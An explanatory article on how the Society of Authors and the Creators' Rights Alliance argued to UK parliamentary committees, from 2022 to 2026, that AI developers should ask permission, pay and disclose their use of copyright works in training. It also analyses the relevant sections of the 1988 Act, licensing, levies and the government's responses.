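# The Society of Authors' evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI and copyright

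## The Society, the copyright law in dispute and how committees use evidence

The Society of Authors is a UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. The novelist Walter Besant founded it in 1884. It has about 12,500 members and advises them on contracts. It also lobbies ministers, above all about copyright, the legal right that lets an author charge for copies of a book.

Since 2023 the Society has made that argument about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Some technology firms have trained these systems on copyright works without permission. The Society has told parliamentary committees that developers should have to ask permission, pay and disclose what they use. It made this case, in its own name or through a wider coalition, to a Lords inquiry on LLMs, a Commons inquiry on creators' pay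 and a second Lords inquiry on AI and copyright.

### The Society and the Creators' Rights Alliance

That coalition is the Creators' Rights Alliance, which also gives evidence in its own name. Its *written evidence (CRF0014)* to an earlier Lords inquiry, from September 2022, listed 24 members and partners, including the Society, the performers' union Equity, the Musicians' Union and the National Union of Journalists. Together they represented more than 350,000 creators.

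The Society and the Alliance have shared leaders. Nicola Solomon was chief executive of the Society and chair of the Alliance, and Anna Ganley, who succeeded her at the Society, has also held both posts. Readers of the parliamentary record therefore need to check which role each was speaking in. The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on 19 September 2023, lists Solomon only as chair of the Alliance. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) records that Ganley appeared on 4 November 2025 as chief executive of the Society, but she mentioned her Alliance post at once and switched between the two roles as she spoke. The 12,500 members she cited belong to the Society, while the "half a million individual creators" and the audio narrators and voiceover artists whose troubles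 she described belong to the Alliance.

Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers, who gave evidence alongside Ganley that day, was vice-chair of the Alliance. Two of the four witnesses on the panel held office in the same coalition, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected witnesses.

### What the 1988 Act forbids and allows

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the owner of copyright in a novel has the exclusive right to copy it in the United Kingdom. Anyone else needs the owner's permission (a licence) to copy all or a substantial part of it, unless an exception applies. Copying includes storing a work electronically and making copies that last only a moment.

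Text and data mining (TDM), the computer analysis of large bodies of material to find patterns, requires copying the material first, as vLex's *UK Withdraws Plans For Broader Text And Data Mining* explains. A person, by contrast, can read a novel and learn from it without copying anything. The legal dispute over what machines may learn from is therefore about copying.

Two exceptions matter here. Section 28A, which ministers added in 2003, permits a temporary copy only if it is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technological process, and has "no independent economic significance". The copy's sole purpose must also be to pass a work through a network between other parties or to enable a lawful use of the work. Web browsing depends on a rule like this because a computer copies every page it displays.

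Section 29A, which dates from 2014, is the UK's text and data mining (TDM) exception. It lets a person with lawful access to a work, such as through a purchase or library subscription, copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A publisher cannot override the exception by contract.

### One novel on its way into a model

Take a novel by a living author, on sale as a paperback and an ebook, that a company wants for training an LLM.

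The company has to get the text. Developers often use automated bots that crawl websites, as the Lords committee describes in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). They may also buy ebooks, scan printed copies or download files from the pirate libraries that Ganley raised with peers in 2025. Each of these routes puts a new file of the novel on the company's machines, and that file is a copy. Section 28A may cover the momentary copies made as the text crosses the network, but it is unlikely to cover the saved file. Section 29A would cover the file if a university researcher had bought the ebook and wanted it only for non-commercial study. It does not cover a company that intends to sell the resulting model. It also does not cover anyone who took the book from a pirate site, because that is not lawful access.

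The company then cleans the text and stores it in a dataset with many others. Each version it keeps is a further, lasting copy, so section 28A no longer applies. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (October 2022), Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, explains that building a dataset means making copies, which may be allowed for research but not for commercial use: "End usage is absolutely key." The protection of section 29A also ends if a university gives its research dataset to a company without the copyright owner's consent.

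During training, software splits the novel into short fragments, loads them into memory in batches and has the model predict what comes next. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. A developer's best argument under section 28A is that the copies in memory are brief. A rightsholder can reply that copying from an unlicensed dataset does not serve a lawful use, and that copies used to build a valuable product have economic significance of their own.

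A separate dispute is whether the trained model still contains the novel. In November 2025 the High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. This was a first-instance ruling about images, and it did not decide whether the copying during training was lawful.

The Act restricts copying only in the United Kingdom, and Tom Kiehl of UK Music, the trade body for the commercial music industry, told peers at the 2025 hearing that much training happens abroad. An author could be right at each of these steps and still have no claim under UK law if the company's servers were in another country.

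### Permission before or objection after

The creators' organisations read the present law as an opt-in system, in which a commercial developer working in the UK must get permission before it copies a work. The European Union chose an opt-out system in 2019. Article 4 of its directive on copyright in the digital single market allows a company to mine works for commercial purposes if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved the right.

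Guadamuz told the Lords committee in 2022 that the EU rule was a good compromise, though so new that nobody knew how it would work. At the same hearing, Paul Fleming, the general secretary of Equity, doubted that individuals could use it, because a single performer would struggle to track and withdraw their work as a large company can. The Creators' Rights Alliance went further in its 2023 *written evidence (LLM0039)* to the inquiry on LLMs. It argued that opting out was impossible because a creator would have to know beforehand that someone intended to use the work, and because a model could not "unlearn" a work once it had taken it in. The novelist described above can post an objection on her own website, but she cannot attach one to a pirated copy she does not know exists.

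The point has remained under discussion because the government consulted on it again in late 2024, this time with opt-out as its preferred option, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

Opt-in is difficult in practice too, because a developer would have to ask so many people for permission. The usual answer is collective licensing, in which creators authorise a non-profit collecting society to act for them. The collecting society sells one licence covering many works, collects the fees, keeps a share for its costs and pays the creators the rest. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, which does this for visual artists, told the Commons committee in 2023 that its share had been 25% when its scheme began in 1999 and had since fallen to 15%. Such a scheme becomes cheaper to run as more members join. The equivalent for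 writers is the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which is separate from the Society of Authors.

Even modest payments would matter to these writers. The Alliance cited research in which the median author whose main occupation was writing earned £7,000 from it in 2022. But the Alliance did not want one licensing scheme for everybody. It feared that publishers and broadcasters would make freelancers sign away AI rights on a "take it or leave it" basis to collect the fees themselves, and it wanted each individual to decide. A collective licence saves developers from asking each author separately, but a workable scheme would need to let each author choose whether to join.

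### The exception that the government proposed and dropped

In 2021 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright policy, asked whether AI called for a change in the law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries* (2023) lists the options. The government could leave the TDM exception alone, only improve licensing, or extend the exception to commercial research. It could also allow mining for any purpose, either with an opt-out, as in the EU, or without one, as in Japan and Singapore.

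In June 2022 the government chose the last and widest of these. Any company would be able to mine any work to which it had lawful access, and the rightsholder could not object. Ministers wanted AI firms to set up in Britain, and the IPO said the change would make the country's copyright law "among the most innovation-friendly in the world". The main safeguard was the requirement for lawful access, which meant a publisher could still charge for an ebook but not for mining it.

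Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, called the proposal "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" when he gave evidence in October 2022. Publishers already sold mining licences, which Conway valued at £335 million a year, and the proposal would let businesses of any size, anywhere in the world, do the same mining for free. The figure was the association's own estimate, and it had an interest in a high one. The objection holds whatever the true sum, because few companies would pay for permission they no longer needed.

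The committee agreed with Conway. Its report of 17 January 2023, *At risk: our creative future*, found that the proposals took too little account of the harm to the creative industries. UK Parliament's notice of the report, *Don’t let complacency jeopardise the creative industries*, calls the proposals "misguided" and urges the IPO to pause them at once. On 1 February George Freeman, the science minister, told the Commons that the exception would not go ahead. *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024) dates the withdrawal to March, but Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining* and Mishcon de Reya both give the February date.

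It is hard to judge how far the committee caused the retreat. Julia Lopez, a minister in the culture department, had already told the committee in November 2022 that she was "fairly confident" the plan would not proceed. Yet even after the report came out, the IPO told the legal news service behind *UK text and data mining copyright exception proposals* that it was still discussing how to implement the plan. The government had therefore not settled its position when the report appeared. In a later Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2023), one peer credited both the committee and the Alliance for Intellectual Property, a lobby group for rightsholders.

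No submission to this inquiry in the Society's own name has been found. Its views reached the committee through the Alliance, whose evidence asked for protection against AI works made from creators' work "without permission or recompense".

The withdrawal left the 1988 Act unchanged, so developers still had no general exception for commercial mining. Authors also gained no new way to find out who had copied their work. Ministers promised a code of practice, and in June 2023 the IPO convened a working group for the two sides to develop it.

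### From a call for evidence to a government response

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and makes recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them. The inquiry behind *At risk*, called "A creative future", went through the usual stages. UK Parliament's *A creative future* (2022) and the inquiry's own page, also titled *A creative future*, give its timetable.

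The committee opened the inquiry on 28 July 2022 and called for evidence by 2 September. Anyone may respond to such a call. Submissions that the committee accepts become written evidence and receive a reference number; the Alliance's was CRF0014. The committee then questioned selected witnesses in public and published transcripts with numbered questions, so readers can trace a remark to its source. It heard Conway and Guadamuz in October and ministers in late November.

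When members write their report, they draw on both written and oral evidence and cite it by number. *At risk*, for example, cites Conway's sledgehammer remark from the transcript. A citation shows that the committee found an argument useful, but not necessarily that it agreed. Arguments can face stiff competition for a committee's attention. For its inquiry on LLMs, the committee that wrote *At risk* heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence.

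The government has two months to respond to a committee report, according to UK Parliament's *Our creative future is at risk* (2023), but it often takes longer. It responded to *At risk* on 26 April 2023, after fourteen weeks. Its response to the Lords report on AI and copyright took ten weeks, from 6 March to 15 May 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*.

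The Society and the Alliance appear in the three later inquiries as follows.

| Inquiry | Who gave evidence, and for which body | Committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, large language models | The Society of Authors, in writing (LLM0044); the Creators' Rights Alliance, in writing (LLM0039), both 2023 | 2 February 2024 |
| Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, creator remuneration | Nicola Solomon, in person, for the Creators' Rights Alliance, 19 September 2023 | April 2024 |
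| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, AI and copyright | Anna Ganley, in person, for the Society of Authors (while also chairing the Alliance), 4 November 2025 | 6 March 2026 |

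## The Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023–24

Five months after ministers dropped the wider mining exception, the Lords committee that had opposed it opened an inquiry into large language models. The inquiry began on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Members wanted to know how the technology might develop over three years and how the government should prepare. Copyright took up only the last of eight chapters in their February 2024 report, but they wrote that they had "even deeper concerns" about it than about the market power of the biggest AI firms.

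### What the Society and the Alliance asked for

The text of the Society's submission, LLM0044, has not been found, so the best guide to it is the report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. According to the committee, the Society said that AI systems "would simply collapse" if they could not train on creators' works, and that technology firms should reward creators fairly. Taken literally, "collapse" is too strong, because a trained model keeps working even if its developer loses access to books. The claim makes more sense for new models, which need text to learn from.

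The Creators' Rights Alliance made a longer list of demands in LLM0039, which it sent in August 2023 on behalf of 19 organisations. The demands were based on opt-in consent. It said developers should assume that a creator has refused until she expressly agrees, and should get her agreement before copying anything, without relying on "blanket agreements". It also asked ministers to rule out any text and data mining exception that would let companies scrape works for LLM datasets without permission.

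The Society also wanted two registers. The first, an idea from UK Music, would show where AI companies got their training material. In the second, developers would declare before starting work what kind of system they meant to build, where its data would come from and how they would protect rightsholders.

The Alliance wanted compensation with a "penal element" for works that developers had already used unlawfully. Developers would bear the whole cost, including the time creators spent pursuing claims. The Alliance argued that a single infringement is usually worth too little to justify a court case, even though millions of them together are worth a great deal to the company responsible. It suggested an ombudsman or adjudicator as a cheaper alternative to the courts.

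Some of these demands are hard to reconcile. The Alliance told peers that recalling a work from a trained model was "impossible and a waste of time", but also wanted the government to make developers recall works they had taken illegally. UK Music's register was based on the assumption that payment would come through collective agreements, whereas the Alliance wanted each creator to decide on licensing.

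The Alliance also passed on a report from the Society that clients were now hiring translators to correct machine translations rather than to translate. Payment for training would not solve this problem, because a translator could receive a fee for her old books and still lose new commissions to the model trained on them.

### The developers' case

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the committee in its submission (LLM0113) that it respected creators' rights and already had deals with publishers such as the Associated Press. It also said it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright now covers "virtually every sort of human expression", as quoted in Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*. The company argued that a model trained only on works old enough to be out of copyright would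 not meet the needs of people today.

Microsoft argued in its evidence (LLM0087) that mining "publicly available and legally accessed works should not require a licence". It said that copyright does not protect ideas and that everyone should be free to read works, learn from them and use technology to do so. Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI all warned that limits on data could produce weaker or more biased models. Stability AI added that requiring developers to obtain licences first would "stifle AI development" and push the work to countries with looser rules.

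These are weak arguments about UK law. Microsoft described what the law should require, but the existing exception for lawfully accessed works covers only non-commercial research. Stability AI relied on fair use, an American doctrine that does not apply to copying in Britain. OpenAI said that "copyright law does not forbid training", but this does not show that any exception covers the copies made during training.

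The argument about quality is better. Books out of copyright are mostly old, so a model trained only on them would have little information about the present. This gives developers a reason to obtain modern works, but does not settle whether they should pay for them.

### Whether models need copyrighted work

The Society and OpenAI therefore agreed that the models depended on copyrighted work, but the Society thought developers should pay for that work, while OpenAI supported an opt-out system. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society later quoted OpenAI's sentence in a position paper as an acknowledgement of the value of written work.

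A business normally has to buy what it cannot operate without, so OpenAI's dependence supports its conclusion only if buying is impractical. The IP Federation made that argument, telling the committee that a licensing framework was "not feasible for large scale AI". The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells such licences, replied that collective licensing was already a "practical" way for developers to get data. The disagreement about principle depends largely on this question of cost and scale.

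The Society's claim, that the models need the work of professional creators, was also narrower than OpenAI's. If copyright covers nearly everything people write, OpenAI's sentence would be true even if a developer never used a novel.

Research since the inquiry has partly tested both claims. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or openly licensed, meaning that its owners let anyone reuse it. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on this text. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar computing power but without limiting itself to such text. The Alliance had named Llama in its evidence as a model trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books.

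So a developer can build a working language model without using anyone's book against their wishes, and "collapse" was an exaggeration. OpenAI's claim is harder to dismiss because it concerned the leading models. The Llama models in the comparison dated from 2023 and were small even then, so matching them two years later does not show that open text could support the best systems. Openly licensed text is also still copyrighted. The experiment therefore does not disprove OpenAI's claim, but it does weaken the case for training without permission.

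Commercial licensing is another option. In later parliamentary evidence, a speaker referred to an upcoming witness whose company trained on licensed data, and to a growing market for such licences in news, publishing and photography.

### Reading, copying and temporary copies

The committee's hearing on 7 November 2023 dealt mainly with copyright. The panel included no one from the Society, the Alliance or any of the large model developers. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association came closest to representing authors, but his members' interests only partly overlap with theirs, as the Alliance's worries about publishers and AI rights had shown.

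Conway told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled books. His main evidence was Books3, which he said contained 120,000 pirated titles. The Alliance had put the number at 72,508, and neither explained how they had counted the titles.

Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University, and Richard Mollet of RELX, a publisher of research and legal information that also builds AI tools, agreed that commercial developers needed permission. Mollet disclosed that Elsevier, part of RELX, belonged to Conway's association. Bosher, the only one of the three without a commercial stake, was also the most careful. Because developers disclosed so little about their data, she declined to say that all AI systems infringed copyright.

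Baroness Harding asked what made the process copying and not reading. Conway answered that developers have to copy the text to process it. He added that the exception for temporary copies could not cover this because it required the original work to have no economic value. This misstates section 28A, where the test is the economic significance of the temporary copy, not of the original work. On Conway's version, the exception could never cover a newspaper's website, and everyone who opened a page would infringe copyright. He may still be right that the exception does not cover developers under the correct test.

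Bosher instead argued that comparisons with reading were misleading, since a reader enjoys a story while a developer reproduces it to create a business. She thought the reason for copying a work mattered, not the method: "it is why you are doing it." This fits her description of copyright's purpose, which is to pay creators so that they go on creating. A court would still have to consider each condition in section 28A.

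The committee described the disagreement over temporary copies but did not resolve it. It accepted that a finished model may hold only statistical traces of the books, but said the difficulty arises earlier, when a developer extracts text from websites and moves it to the machines that process it.

### What the committee concluded

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, would not tell the committee how the government understood the law. Ministers were waiting for the courts to decide. Rob Sherman of Meta thought that could take "a decade or more", and Conway, on the opposing side, also spoke of ten years of litigation. The committee used their agreement to reject the government's position. It added that the parties might settle or that judges might decide on narrow grounds. In the meantime creators would lose money and the disputed practices would become normal.

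The report's central judgement, in paragraph 245, was that however valuable LLMs might be, it was not fair for technology firms to make large profits from other people's work "without permission or compensation". This was a finding about fairness, and the committee called the application of the law "complex". It asked the government to publish its view on whether copyright law protected rightsholders well enough and, if there was major uncertainty, to set out options for changing the law.

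It also recommended that if the IPO's talks on a voluntary code of practice had not produced a settlement by spring 2024, the government should set out options and prepare to resolve the dispute itself, by legislation if necessary.

The practical recommendations dealt with three problems:

- **Crawlers.** DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, explained that publishers could not always tell whether a company's bot was collecting pages for its search engine or for AI training. A publisher that blocked the bot might lose readers who came from search. The committee wanted developers to say what each crawler was for.
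- **Licensed data.** The government should work with licensing agencies and the owners of data collections to create datasets large enough for LLM training. It should also use its own purchasing to encourage good practice.
- **Checking.** The code should give rightsholders a way to check training data for their work. Conway had suggested a searchable catalogue. Google DeepMind called such schemes technically "challenging", to which PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that developers should have built record-keeping into their products from the start.

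The committee did not adopt the creators' position on permission. In paragraph 252 it called for a code that would let creators exercise their rights "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis". The Alliance had rejected opting out altogether, and Getty Images, the picture agency, called it a way to "ask for forgiveness later". OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Stability AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha took the opposite view. Mollet, although a rightsholder, said the EU's opt-out worked "tolerably well", but that it was harder to attach a refusal to individual works scattered around the internet than to a whole platform.

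Paragraph 252 is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 245. If using a work without permission is unfair, an opt-out system is fair only if an author's silence counts as permission, and the committee did not explain why it should. It did not recommend compensation for past use or a right for each creator to decide on licensing. Its proposal for datasets relied on agencies and data owners, not on individual consent.

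### The end of the talks on a code

The recommendations on crawlers and on checking training data had a further weakness because the committee wanted the IPO's code to cover both. On 6 February 2024, four days after the report came out, the government announced that there would be no code.

In early 2023, the government accepted a recommendation by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, to announce a clear policy on intellectual property and generative AI. It promised a code of practice by the summer. Computer Weekly reported that an AI firm that signed up could expect rightsholders to offer it "a reasonable licence" in return. Linklaters' *UK Spring Budget IP vs generative AI back to the drawing board* notes that the government left open the option of legislating if the two sides could not agree.

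The bargain was flawed because a company that believes it needs no licence gains little from the promise of one. Conway made a similar point at the November hearing, saying the talks would "run aground" unless technology companies acknowledged that copyright applied to them. Mollet, on the same panel, doubted that the sides were "so far apart". Conway proved right. The government admitted that the working group would not agree "an effective voluntary code", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code*. Out-Law News reported that the government had promised further proposals soon, based on greater transparency about training data.

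### The government's answer

The science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), sent the government's response on 17 April, restating the basic rule that copying needs a licence or an exception. This was close to the acknowledgement Conway had wanted, but ministers then described the application of copyright law to AI models as disputed and declined to comment on cases before the courts. They agreed that developers should be more open about training data and said they would work out what was "technically feasible" and "proportionate". They praised licensing deals and described collective licensing as one way to give developers data at scale. They set out no options for legislation, although these had been due by spring.

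Baroness Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, replied on 2 May that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted the "failed series of roundtables" on copyright with the roughly £400 million she said ministers had allocated to the AI Safety Institute. In her letter, Donelan had put the investment in the institute at £100 million. Stowell also rejected the argument about court cases, saying that ministers could express an intention to clear up uncertainty in the law without commenting on any lawsuit. She wrote that by holding back they were giving "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

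In May Stowell wrote that copyright law "needs updating", which went further than her committee's February report. The report had asked for options if the government found major uncertainty. The Publishers Association was also unhappy with the government's response and complained that it had made no "tangible commitments" to protect the creative industries, according to The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report*.

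In her reply of 16 May, Donelan (2024) conceded that the copyright framework might need "legal clarification". She said its purpose was to support both developers' access to works and creators' control over them, but did not say whether this would mean a stronger duty to ask permission or a new exception with an opt-out. Parliament published the letter on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called a general election. Labour won the election, and the question passed to its government.

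The Society meanwhile wrote directly to companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta, declaring that its members "do not authorise or otherwise grant permission" for the use of their works in generative AI. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors writes to AI firms demanding appropriate remuneration and consent* reports that the Society demanded that developers get authors' agreement before any use. The Society read the law as already requiring permission, which would make the letter unnecessary. Under an opt-out system the letter might not be enough, because a crawler looks for a machine-readable refusal on the page it is copying.

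### The debate of November 2024

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Baroness Featherstone, who had been a member of the committee, quoting the Society's evidence that AI systems "would simply collapse" without access to original talent. She used it to argue, as the Society had, that creators must be paid.

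Featherstone had served on the committee that accepted either opt-in or opt-out, but now she said that opting out would not work, because artists do not control all the web addresses where their work appears and most people who could opt out do not know that they can. She also said that publishers who refused AI training would disappear from the internet, a stronger claim than DMG Media's evidence that it could not be sure what it would lose by blocking a bot. She called for a legal duty on developers to keep records of their training material.

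Stowell did not rule out an opt-out system, but she said she would be disappointed if ministers proposed one without a transparency framework and a means of enforcement. In her view, rightsholders needed to be able to check whether a crawler had complied with their opt-out, and developers who ignored it should face real penalties. She said a rightsholder's only remedy at present was a risky court case that would probably bring little money.

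Vallance, by then Lord Vallance of Balham, answered as minister. His advice had led to the failed code, and Stowell reminded the House that he had favoured an opt-out in his previous role. Vallance acknowledged that rightsholders wanted control, payment and transparency, and that developers regarded high-quality material as a "prerequisite" for training leading models in Britain. He did not say which claim should prevail, but he announced the formal consultation in which the government later favoured an opt-out.

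## The Commons culture committee's work on creator remuneration, 2023–24

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee took a firmer line on permission than the Lords committee did five months later. In *Connected tech*, published on 30 August 2023, MPs asked ministers not to pursue a broad text and data mining exception and to "be clear that licences are required to use copyrighted content in AI". Ministers had already withdrawn the exception in February, so the recommendation was mainly a warning against reviving it.

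The MPs thought existing law, which has an exception only for non-commercial research, struck "an appropriate balance". They accepted that small AI developers might struggle to get licences, but they proposed to solve this with better licensing schemes. They also asked the government to consider how creators could find out whether developers had wrongly used their work, and what redress they should have.

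The committee based this firm position on little testimony. The inquiry had begun in May 2022 as a study of connected devices such as smart speakers. Svana Gisla, who produced the virtual concert ABBA Voyage, called the exception "terrible". The artist Yiyun Kang also disliked it, but thought most countries might adopt something similar. Google and Amazon sent witnesses from their Android and Alexa businesses. The MPs took the developers' case for the exception largely from the IPO, which had heard that licences were costly and hard to obtain when a work had many owners. The Society of Authors, whose position was close to the committee's, does not appear among the witnesses or the published written submissions.

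### Solomon's case on pay and contracts

Three weeks later the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee held a hearing on how creators are paid. Nicola Solomon appeared as chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance, but much of her evidence was about the Society's own members. She said that 70% of them had received no Covid support, because their mix of employment, self-employment and limited companies fitted none of the schemes. The Society's hardship fund was making grants of around £1,500, and applications had "gone up massively".

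Solomon described a "winner takes all economy" in which middle-ranking writers could no longer earn the living they once did. She blamed weak bargaining power. An individual who badly wants the work negotiates with a multinational company or a platform that offers standard terms, and someone else is usually willing to accept them.

Her main remedy was for the government to make law the minimum contract terms sought by the Alliance's CREATOR campaign. Every creator would have a written contract, clear accounts, and fair payment for each use of the work, including new uses. A company that failed to exploit a work could not simply hold on to it. Creators would receive credit for all uses and could not waive their moral rights, which include the right to be named as author. Solomon said each of these terms was in force somewhere in the world, and pointed to France for its strong contract rules.

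She also objected that the Unfair Contract Terms Act does not protect creators when they deal in copyright. Removing that exclusion would probably achieve less than she implied, because the Act mainly controls clauses that limit a party's liability. It would not shorten a contract or add a royalty.

Competition law was another obstacle. It treats self-employed writers as separate businesses, which risk forming an illegal cartel if they agree their prices together. Solomon said this often prevented unions from negotiating for their members, and asked for a change in the law to let creative workers bargain collectively.

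### A contract older than AI training

Solomon told the MPs that authors sign contracts for the life of copyright, which is their own life plus 70 years, although most books sell for no more than about ten years. If a novelist signed such a contract in 1998 and dies in 2043, it could run until the end of 2113. Neither she nor her publisher would have considered in 1998 what the book was worth for training a language model.

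If a developer now wants a licence, the person who can grant it depends on what she signed:

- **She granted only print and ebook rights and kept the rest.** The publisher cannot license training. The developer must ask the novelist, or a collecting society that she has authorised, and the fee is hers after any costs.
- **She granted an exclusive licence for every use, including uses not yet invented.** The publisher can agree without asking her. She receives whatever share the contract gives her, and the publisher may be able to set it against an advance that the book has not yet earned back.
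- **She sold the copyright outright.** The new owner grants the licence and keeps the money, unless the contract promised her a share.

Many contracts are less clear. A grant of "electronic rights", for instance, might cover training or only ebooks.

An opt-in law would therefore give the novelist a veto only if she had kept the relevant right. Otherwise, the developer would need her publisher's permission instead. Solomon's contract terms would help with payment, and might return the rights to the novelist if the publisher had stopped selling the book. Credit is harder to apply to training, since a model's developer could do little more than list her among millions of other authors. Solomon did not say whether the new terms would cover contracts already signed, and if they covered only future ones, they would not help this novelist.

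Musicians had already faced a similar problem with streaming. At a second hearing, in December 2023, Hyojung Sun of the University of York told the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee that many musicians who signed between the 1960s and the early 2000s were still tied to life-of-copyright contracts. Their royalty rates were 10% or less, compared with 25% in modern streaming deals. Merck Mercuriadis, whose business invested in song catalogues, said such contracts were very hard to renegotiate. The comparison with books is imperfect because a contract to sell recordings covers streaming more naturally than a contract to publish a novel covers AI training. That difference could help authors, who still own any rights they did not grant.

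### What Solomon asked for on AI

Solomon set out her demands on AI near the end of the September hearing, when the Labour MP Kevin Brennan invited her to add to his own "manifesto". She wanted the IPO to "stand up and say that it is copyright infringement" to train on works without a licence, and wanted legislation if anyone disputed this. She wanted developers to disclose what had gone into their systems and what was coming out. She also wanted creators to be able to refuse the use of their work, to be paid if they allowed it, and to have effective means of enforcement. She called for good licensing schemes as well, since each payment might be tiny.

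A statement from the IPO would have put pressure on developers, but it would not have bound a court. Developers already disputed that they needed licences, so legislation was the more important demand. Her claim that "all uses must be paid for" was also too broad if she meant it literally, because the research exception the MPs had just endorsed requires no payment.

Solomon was less exact about permission than the Alliance had been a month earlier, when it insisted on opt-in consent in its evidence to the Lords. She told the MPs that creators should be able to refuse "if you want to", which an opt-out system would also allow. The rest of her evidence gives no sign that she had softened the Alliance's position.

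No AI developer was there to answer her. Brennan said technology companies were telling the IPO that they needed no licence and would go to Singapore or Japan if Britain insisted on one. Richard Combes of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society had the same understanding, but believed some companies were interested in how licensing might work.

### The Smart Fund as a model

Brennan then asked Solomon whether an AI licence should set aside some money for new talent, given how hard it is to trace a system's output back to particular works. She replied that this was "exactly the idea of the Smart Fund", a proposal the collecting societies had explained to the MPs earlier that morning.

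The Smart Fund would pay creators for private copying, such as when someone moves songs or films between their own devices. Manufacturers would contribute a small part of the value of each phone, tablet or similar device, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Supporters estimated it would raise £250 million to £300 million a year. Divided equally among the 500,000 creators whom Solomon said the Alliance's organisations represented, that would be £500 to £600 each before costs.

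Andy Harrower of Directors UK said that 45 other countries had similar systems. Most countries let people make private copies without permission and charge a levy in return, according to the music business news service CMU (*“Fundamental reform of music streaming” must come soon, say MPs*, 2024). Britain allowed private copying without a levy in 2014, but the exception did not survive opposition from the creative industries.

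The witnesses disagreed slightly about who would bear the cost. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society cited a ten-year study of prices that found no increase caused by levies abroad. The actor John Hollingworth thought buyers would not mind paying an extra £2 or £3. Selhi said technology companies and their trade body, techUK, had not replied when the campaign approached them.

A levy paid into a common fund would compensate creators for AI training without the need to trace each use. Nobody can measure how much one novel contributed to a chatbot's answer, just as nobody records every song that people copy at home. A levy on AI services sold in Britain could also collect money from companies that UK copyright law struggles to reach because they trained their models abroad.

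A levy on devices is much harder to justify. Countries charge device makers for private copying because rightsholders cannot license millions of households one by one. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they can keep records of what they copy. A device levy would also charge people who bought a phone and never used AI, while a developer that sold no devices would pay nothing.

A more serious conflict concerns consent. A private copying levy compensates creators for copying that they cannot refuse. BILETA, an association of law and technology academics, has proposed the same exchange for AI, with a broad mining exception and a levy on people who use AI systems to generate work that competes with human creators' work. The novelist in the example would receive some money but lose any right to refuse. Selhi, who told the MPs about a French proposal for an AI levy, also wanted them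 not to change copyright exceptions. The Smart Fund is therefore a useful model for sharing out licence fees, but a levy that replaced permission would go against one of Solomon's main demands.

### The report of April 2024

The committee published its report on creator remuneration on 10 April 2024, two months after the government abandoned the IPO's talks on a code of practice. The MPs doubted that further talks would achieve anything without clear aims. They were concerned that "the status quo simply favours AI developers", since creators had no practical way to stop companies that they believed were already using their work without a licence.

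The committee asked the government to ensure that creators had "proper mechanisms to enforce their consent" and received fair compensation. It also said ministers should set measurable objectives for their next talks with the two sides and a firm deadline for legislating if the talks failed. These recommendations matched Solomon's demands on consent, payment and enforcement, but they left the government to choose the deadline and did not specify what the legislation should contain.

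The Alliance's campaign most clearly influenced the recommendations on contracts. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Creator Remuneration*, the MPs asked ministers to carry out the proposals of the Good Work Review, a study of working conditions in the creative industries, and to use the CREATOR campaign as a basis for fair working standards. Solomon had wanted the terms made law, which would have gone further.

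The committee recommended a statutory private copying scheme. One reason was that many EU countries bar their collecting societies from paying societies in countries without one, so British creators could lose payments they already received from abroad. At the least, MPs wanted a scheme that protected those payments. They made this recommendation separately from the one on AI and did not propose a device levy as payment for AI training.

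They also called for a Freelancers' Commissioner with powers to work across government departments. Combes had suggested the role at the September hearing, and Solomon supported it. She said official reports had begun to mention freelancers, but the solutions in them were still designed for employees and large employers.

### The government's response

The new Labour government responded almost seven months later, on 1 November 2024. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Creator remuneration* (2024) records that ministers did not commit to a private copying scheme but would consider ways to deal with lost royalties. They promised only to explore the case for a commissioner. They also pointed to the Employment Rights Bill, an answer close to the kind Solomon had complained about.

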